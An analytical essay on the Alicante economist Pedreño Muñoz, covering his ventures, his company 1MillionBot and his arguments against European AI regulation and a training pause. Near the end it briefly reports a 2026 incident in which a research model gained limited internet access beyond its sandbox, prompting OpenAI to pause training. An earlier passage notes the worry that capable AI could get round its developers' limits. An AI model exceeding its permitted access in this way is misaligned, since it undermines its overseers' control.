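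The date of his appointment at Universia matters because El Temps portrayed his resignation as rector as a sacrifice. The biographies give only the year he started, 2000. He was still rector when the portal opened in July. He had announced that he would step down on 22 December, but the decree that formally ended his tenure came only in February 2001, according to Saber. If he left on 22 December and the biographies are right about the year, he either took up the post in the last nine days of December or was appointed while still rector. The job may instead have begun in early 2001, with "2000" only an approximate date.

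He knew his future employer well, having worked with the bank on the library since at least 1999. But this doesn't show that he had an offer when he announced his resignation on 28 November. Even if he had one, he may also have hoped that leaving would save Medpark. He most likely resigned first and moved to Universia soon after, though the dates don't prove that order.

### Courses, an observatory and a tower

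After Universia, Pedreño returned to the university and ran its Institute of International Economics. His projects from then on were smaller, and there is much less independent evidence about them.

| Project | Form | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMOOC | Project with a governing council, which he coordinated | Open online courses on entrepreneurship | Running by February 2014 |
| ADEI | Observatory, which he directs; legal form unclear | Analysis and development of the internet | Unclear |
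| AlicanTEC | Non-profit association, which he co-founded | Promoting the digital economy in Alicante | Unclear |
| Torre Juana OST | Technology campus, which he founded | AI, sustainability and culture | From January 2019 |

UNO Magazine's biographical note calls Pedreño a pioneer in Spain of massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join over the internet, usually for free. The claim is plausible, and the Cervantes library still listed UniMOOC among its partner sites in 2019. But the usual measures of such courses are how many people enrol and how many finish, and his biographies give neither. They are no more specific about what ADEI and AlicanTEC have achieved.

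Torre Juana OST is the closest he came to a second Medpark, though it is far smaller and, as a private venture, did not depend on a university's planning powers. The Org also lists him as a co-founder of IT&IS Siglo XXI, a limited company, but gives no results for either. Assessing the campus fairly would require knowing how many tenants it has, how many people they employ and how many of the tenants would have set up in Alicante anyway.

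### 1MillionBot

1MillionBot, which makes AI assistants that answer questions for public bodies, universities and companies, has the strongest record of these ventures. In October 2024 it received the Ángela Ruiz Robles prize, Spain's national computing award for companies, from the Sociedad Científica Informática de España and the BBVA Foundation. In his acceptance speech, *Discurso de agradecimiento*, Pedreño Muñoz (2024) said that the company had worked for more than 30 universities and over a hundred town councils, and had provided answers about Covid for more than 400 institutions. He said it had also worked with the United Nations Development Programme on violence against women in Central America, Nigeria and Kuwait.

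The UNDP work illustrates why an assistant needs approved material. Suppose a woman asks, in her own words, where she can report a threat. A language model working alone builds its reply from patterns learned in training and may give her a telephone number that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the customer can approve a set of texts in advance. In a common design, software cuts these texts into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and looks for the closest match. If the minimum score for similarity is 0.60, and a passage on making a complaint scores 0.82 while one on a shelter's opening hours scores 0.31, the program gives the model the first passage and instructs it to answer only from that text. If no passage reaches the minimum, the assistant should say it has no answer and refer her to a person.

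An older, more rigid design has no generative model. It sorts each question into one of a fixed list of topics and returns an answer that a person wrote beforehand. It cannot invent a telephone number, but it works poorly for questions nobody anticipated. Both designs can choose the wrong passage or repeat an outdated one, so somebody has to maintain the material.

Pedreño described the company's platform, Millie, as a way to control conventional language AI that also connects to any advanced generative model. A system built on it could therefore use either kind of AI or both, and he didn't specify which the UNDP used. Being able to change models is useful because a better one usually appears before long. Millie also has a dashboard that shows customers what people ask. A town council might learn from it, for example, that residents cannot find a form on its website.

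The award is the strongest outside evidence in the company's favour because computing specialists chose the winner, but it is evidence more about the technology than the business. According to Pedreño, the jury cited the company's innovative work on language processing and its sophisticated platform. The customer numbers also come from him, and they don't separate town councils that pay every year from those that tried an assistant once.

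1MillionBot's undated team page lists 34 staff, including four at Lucentia Lab, a data firm listed as part of the team. Its board includes a José Antonio Villasante. Santander appointed a man of that name to the first board of the Cervantes library's foundation. If he is the same person, Pedreño's connection with Santander's university programme has lasted more than twenty years.

### What the ventures did for Alicante

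The best argument that Pedreño helped Alicante build a technology sector starts with the library. It gave programmers, linguists and philologists steady work on processing Spanish text long before this was fashionable, employing about 100 people in 2002 and about 80 in 2005. By 2019 its laboratory had tools for analysing word forms and summarising texts automatically. 1MillionBot works in the same field and city, and employs linguists with doctorates. On this view, the library trained people and built a reputation, AlicanTEC and Torre Juana brought companies together, and 1MillionBot sold the result.

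The story is plausible, but most of the links between its stages have not been established. Establishing them would require tracing people or software from the library to the later companies. Alicante also had some of the expertise before the library existed. The computer scientist who was the library's technical director from 2005 to 2016 had finished his doctorate there in 1997, on how computers can infer the rules of a language from examples. Pedreño may deserve credit for seeing what the university could do with such people, rather than for creating their expertise.

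Public money has since built much of the sector too. The regional government set up Distrito Digital, a hub for technology companies, and supported ELLIS Alicante, a research centre in a European network of AI laboratories. The university's science park reports more than 600 employees, around eighteen times the number of people listed on 1MillionBot's team page. This comparison leaves out Torre Juana's tenants, who would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

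Pedreño's clearest contribution to the local economy therefore came while he was running a public university with a bank's funding. His private ventures have produced at least one company that experts in its field considered worthy of a national prize. The larger claim that these ventures made Alicante a technology centre needs support from independent accounts and job figures.

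## From digital economics to the argument about Europe and AI

Pedreño came to AI through the economics of the internet. From 2014 he chaired ADEI, an observatory on the internet's economic development in Spain. Google was among its backers, according to Fundación Banco Santander's *Inteligencia Artificial & Pensamiento Crítico*, the report of a 2023 debate he attended. The Spanish government then made him an adviser on AI, and he went on to publish two books and give a series of talks.

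### An expert group without a white paper

On 14 November 2017 José María Lassalle, the secretary of state for digital affairs, presented a group of nine experts who were to write a white paper on AI and big data within six months (Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital, *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*, 2017). They were to describe how companies and public bodies used data, and their recommendations would contribute to an ethical code for the public sector and a code of good practice for business.

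Pedreño was the only professor of economics in the group. The ministry's list of members, *Integrantes del Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*, includes data specialists from BBVA, Telefónica and Vodafone, two professors of civil law, a United Nations data scientist and the head of AlgorithmWatch, which scrutinises automated decisions. The group's remit was the social, legal and ethical implications of AI. Pedreño later complained about similar discussions and wanted an industrial strategy instead.

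The six months ended in May 2018, and the government lost a vote of no confidence at the start of June. The draft had still not appeared when Pedreño launched an ebook on the same subject that year, according to the Parc Científic Universitat de València's *Presentation of the ebook 'Big Data and Artificial Intelligence'*. The next government started again. Its science ministry worked with its own experts from late 2018, as Revista Nuve's *La inteligencia artificial es el fundamento de la llamada cuarta revolución industrial* reported, and the Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades (2019) published a strategy for AI research in March 2019. This was a separate document from another ministry, though it covers some of the same topics, including public-sector data and ethics.

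The white paper seems never to have been published, most likely because the government changed, though nobody involved seems to have confirmed this. Fundación Banco Santander dates Pedreño's membership of the group to 2017–2019, so the group may have formally existed for some time after its deadline. The nearest thing to a published result, though it had no official status, is the ebook *Big Data e Inteligencia Artificial* (2018), by Moreno Izquierdo, Iranzo Cabrera and colleagues, including Pedreño and Javier Plaza, one of the group's two lawyers.

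### Two books with Luis Moreno

Luis Moreno, an economist who directs the University of Alicante's research group on innovation and AI, also co-wrote the ebook. He and Pedreño later wrote *Europa frente a EE. UU. y China* ("Europe against the US and China", 2020) and *España en la nube* ("Spain in the cloud", 2023). Both were self-published through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. They therefore lacked the outside check of a publisher's acceptance, though that is not evidence of their quality either way.

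The 2020 book is about more than regulation, which it is known for attacking. Its 14 chapters also cover research spending, start-ups that fail to grow, education, talent and public administration, and each makes proposals, according to the Fundación Rafael del Pino's notice *Europe, Spain and the digital divide in the global economy*. The notice announced a launch in Madrid on Tuesday 14 December, which must be 2021. The Iberian director of Amazon Web Services was on the panel.

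Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and was by then a Google vice-president, wrote a preface. In the English edition, Pedreño and Moreno's *Europe vs USA and China*, he summarises their worry that regulators, in their zeal to protect people from "real or imagined harms", had also hobbled new applications of AI. He also blames the failure to bring enough European research to market. Cerf was not a neutral reader, since his employer had been in repeated disputes with European regulators. The other preface, by J. C. Díez, concedes that the change will have victims and that social policy must protect them.

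The 2023 book narrows the subject to Spain. The question in its subtitle is whether the country will be a "startup nation" or the country of youth unemployment. The book argues that only AI can keep Spanish firms competitive in sectors such as tourism and farming.

### The TELOS essay

Pedreño condensed all this in *IA generativa. ¿España en la nube o en las nubes?*, a November 2023 article for TELOS, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica. The title plays on the difference between being in the cloud, which means using cheap computing over the internet, and having one's head in the clouds. He writes that Spain and most of Europe are in the clouds.

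He begins with ethics. He says a strong ethical debate is desirable in a country that leads in AI, and he thinks the White House was right to call in the big AI companies. In Europe the same debate comes before any effective strategy for building the technology, and the resulting preventive rules stunt European AI companies.

Next he turns to the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He argues that AI is global, that open models such as Meta's LLaMA, which anyone can download and run, spread it everywhere, and that a pause would bind only those who accepted it. He thinks it would be imprudent for the US and Europe to stop while China, Russia, India and North Korea carried on. He sees a greater danger in Europe and the US failing to lead, or in a few companies keeping AI for themselves.

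He therefore recommends less regulation and more education and investment. He describes presenting AI products to audiences who respond with suspicion and talk mainly about lost jobs. In his view, reports of the models' mistakes then reassure people that they can ignore the technology, and prohibitive regulation seems to offer them safety. In response, he points to AI's benefits, citing the computer scientist Nuria Oliver on climate change and cancer, and a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could create value comparable to the United Kingdom's GDP.

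Pedreño's argument about jobs is thin. He says AI will take over repetitive tasks and free workers for more valuable ones. Whether an employer then keeps as many workers depends on demand for what they make, which he doesn't discuss. Díez wrote more frankly in the preface about the people who would lose out.

He based his picture of a pessimistic country on his own experience of audiences. In *España ante la inteligencia artificial*, Ros-Medina, Mayor-Balsas and colleagues (2025) found an optimistic view of AI's future in Spain among the people they interviewed, although interviews can't show how common that view is. Others thought Spaniards worried too little. Two months before the essay, the Socialist MEP Ibán García del Blanco called for more public awareness of what AI could do in the wrong hands, in his foreword to a report by ORCG (2023), a group that studies catastrophic risks.

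Oliver's position is also awkward for his argument. She was the main speaker at the 2023 debate they both attended, and the report drawn largely from her talk calls AI an essential tool for problems like climate change. The report also discusses privacy, discrimination, opacity and false content at length, and concludes that regulation is one of the key issues. It cites Pedreño's 2020 book as evidence of Europe's weakness. Evidently someone can share his view of the benefits without thinking that ethics has crowded out everything else.

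### What he means by control

The essay ends with five aims. AI should be controlled, optimised, democratised, ethically managed and empowering for people.

"Control" has a modest meaning here. Pedreño's example is an assistant limited to selected information or to answers that people have approved beforehand, which is a sensible requirement for a town council or a law firm. This has little to do with controlling highly capable AI, where the worry is that a system will act on its own and get round the limits its developers set. A list of approved answers doesn't help with that, because people want such a system for work that nobody has specified in advance.

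He used the word more broadly on 8 March 2024, when he opened a national congress on AI in nursing in Elche before more than 500 professionals. The newspaper Información (2024) reported that he said humans must keep control. AI could help diagnose illness, but people had to review the results, and a human had to decide wherever a fundamental right was at stake. He also said that regulation was needed and should be effective. He gave organ donation as a model, saying that Spain led the world in it because its rules were clear, simple and workable. This position is more careful than "less regulation" and easier to defend.

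### The company behind the argument

Pedreño chairs 1MillionBot, the prize-winning maker of AI assistants, and the essay recommends such assistants. He writes that products offering this kind of control already exist in Spain but that the business culture is sceptical of them. The essay's byline describes him as a professor who has written more than 70 books and does not mention the company. In a footnote he thanks the technology teams of 1MillionBot and Lucentia for discussing the five aims with him, and the bibliography lists 1MillionBot's website under the description "leader in artificial intelligence". Neither mention discloses that he chaired the company.

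The overlap became clearer over the following year. In Elche he presented a similar list of aims as the great challenges facing Europe, and in his prize speech of 21 October 2024 he said that his company's products address these challenges.

| Essay, November 2023: aims for Spain and the EU | Elche lecture, March 2024: challenges for Europe | Prize speech, October 2024: what 1MillionBot's products address |
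|---|---|---|
| Control and optimise AI | Control and optimise AI | Control and optimise AI |
| Manage it ethically | Manage it | Manage it |
| Democratise it | Open it to small and medium-sized firms | Democratise its use in small and medium-sized firms |
| – | Tailor-made solutions for firms, sectors and public bodies | Tailor-made solutions for firms, sectors and public bodies |
| Empower people | Empower people through training | Empower people |

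Pedreño's commercial interest in AI probably predates both books. An undated note in UNO Magazine describes him as chairman of 1MillionBot and a current member of the government's expert group, which suggests that he already had the company by 2019. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, since he may have founded the company because he believed them. But in the essay he discounts Elon Musk's support for a pause because Musk had something to gain, and readers should have been able to apply the same test to Pedreño.

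The October 2024 speech is also the latest known dated statement of his views. In it he hoped for a European AI that mattered and respected ethical and legal principles. His views on events since then are unknown.

### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Europe was behind in AI before most of the rules that people now blame for the gap took effect. *Una nota sobre el estado de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2022), by Moreno-Izquierdo, Navarro-Navarro and colleagues, cites a 2017 McKinsey study that put investment in AI, counting company research and venture capital, at $4 billion in Europe, $12 billion in Asia and $23 billion in the United States. The EU's general data protection law applied only from May 2018, and the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Older European rules may have done some harm, but the AI Act cannot have caused a gap that existed seven years earlier.

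The same paper draws on the 2020 book for its list of causes. The first are the absence of European technology giants and the shortage of finance for start-ups. The second is fragmentation, because European countries decide and invest separately and lose the advantages of scale. Alongside fragmentation, the paper lists bureaucracy and regulation, which it says slow or even damage a digital economy. So the book Pedreño wrote with Moreno supports a more balanced diagnosis than the one he gave in TELOS.

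The paper also describes a second gap, between the more innovative European countries and those of the south and east, including Spain. EU law is a less convincing explanation for this gap, because Sweden and Spain have the same EU rules. Spain spent 1.41 per cent of GDP on research and development in 2020, against a target of 2 per cent. AI made up a smaller share of its research articles than in any of the six other European countries compared, and its pupils came fourth from bottom in mathematics among 16 countries. Many Spanish firms are small or family-run, take fewer risks and find it harder to borrow. Some of these indicators are crude (school mathematics, for example, is only loosely related to skill in AI), and national bureaucracy could still contribute to the gap.

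The big differences between the United States and the EU in AI funding were in defence and private capital. The United States government put just over $5 billion into AI in 2020, but more than three-quarters of it was military. The civilian part, $1.1 billion, was similar to the €1 billion or more a year that the EU planned to spend from its own budget between 2021 and 2027, not counting spending by member states.

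Enrique Dans, a Spanish professor of innovation, gives most weight to fragmentation. In *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial no solo regularla* (2025), he complains of too many local initiatives and disconnected programmes, with funds lost to bureaucracy. This partly supports Pedreño, who also objects to bureaucracy. But the remedy for fragmentation would be larger cross-border programmes, which cutting rules alone would not produce.

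Some critics reject the choice altogether. The legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas titled a July 2025 talk *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, "on the false choice between regulation and innovation". Luis Bouza García, in the 2025 journal issue *La innovación y sus barreras*, treats the supposed dilemma as a construction of the big technology companies. The best case for this view may be Pedreño's own example of organ donation, where clear rules allowed hospitals to do more. A hospital is likewise more willing to buy a diagnostic system if it knows who is liable when the system is wrong.

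Pedreño still has a point about small companies. If proving compliance costs €200,000 whatever the size of the firm, that is a fifth of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.002 per cent for one with sales of €10 billion. Badly designed rules aimed at large companies can therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers mainly affect the companies that build large models, most of them American, and have much less effect on a firm that builds assistants on top of them. But for a small European company trying to build a general-purpose model, €15 million could be more than a year's revenue.

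EU policy has meanwhile moved some way towards his position. A plenary vote on 26 March 2026 opened the first reading of a limited reform of the AI rules, according to the legal magazine Economist & Jurist. In the same quarter, the Council of the EU widened the remit of Europe's joint supercomputing body so it could help create AI "gigafactories", according to Pérez-Llorca's *THE CODE* (2026). If Europe gets the computing power and still lags, the case against regulation will look stronger.

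### Would a pause be futile?

Pedreño is right that a pause would work poorly if only some of the leading developers observed it, but his example of LLaMA doesn't quite show this. The open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The LLaMA models of 2023 were weaker than that, so people could have kept using and sharing them during the pause. Open models also need a developer to train them, and LLaMA's developer was an American company that an American pause would have bound. The spread of existing models makes it hard to withdraw them, but the letter did not propose withdrawing them.

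The harder problem is that rivals could keep training. Pedreño's case against a pause has become stronger on this point, because open models now follow the best closed ones more closely, so a country that stopped alone would have a smaller lead to lose. An effective pause would need an agreement that included China and a way to check that everyone kept to it. Pedreño treats this as impossible without considering how it might be done, when he could equally have concluded that governments should negotiate.

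He also appeals to authority, saying that Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who opposed the pause, spoke from much firmer knowledge than the signatories. But LeCun worked for Meta, which made LLaMA, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computing with LeCun, signed the letter. Experts were divided, so citing those on one side doesn't settle the question.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company reported that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. The pause shows that a developer can stop without waiting for its competitors and use the time to fix a specific fault. Eleven days is too short to show much about how a long halt would harm competitiveness, which was Pedreño's concern.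 The fault, however, was a problem of control in the sense that his essay leaves out.

Pedreño's dismissal of science fiction has some expert support in Spain. Cristian Canton, who heads AI research at the national supercomputing centre, told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is not going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. But that risk grows as capable models spread freely, so the openness Pedreño cites against a pause adds to the danger Canton describes.

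### Does cheap access prevent concentration?

Pedreño shares his critics' fear that a few corporations will monopolise AI, which he thinks would severely weaken local industry and deepen inequality. His proposed response is to widen access to the technology. He has written that a small business can, for a small monthly fee, put a model like ChatGPT on its website and compete with large firms on customer service, and he regretted that Spain had not made full use of the EU's recovery funds for this.

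Small firms may benefit from using AI, but that doesn't make its ownership less concentrated. Imagine a thousand hotels that each pay €50 a month for the same assistant. Each serves its guests better, but so do the others, so none gains much on its neighbours. Together they may catch up with the big chains, as Pedreño hopes. Meanwhile, the supplier of the underlying model has a thousand customers and a growing income, and it can raise the price once they depend on it. Pedreño writes that a few companies had AI to themselves until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release increased the number of users, but a single company still owned ChatGPT.

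A report from the Fundación Pablo Iglesias (2026), which is close to Spain's Socialist party, places power further down the chain, with whoever controls the chips, cloud services, data, models and distribution channels. Dans similarly argues in *Europa quiere soberania tecnologica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro* (2026) that Europe depends on the United States in almost every critical layer of the digital economy, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud. On this view, cloud computing, which Pedreño praises for spreading technology around the world, is also one of the areas where ownership is most concentrated.

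Software that can switch between models, like his company's platform, makes customers less dependent on any one model supplier. Open models reduce that dependence further because customers can run them on their own machines. Neither gives Europe its own chips or data centres, which require the kind of capital that Moreno's group found missing.
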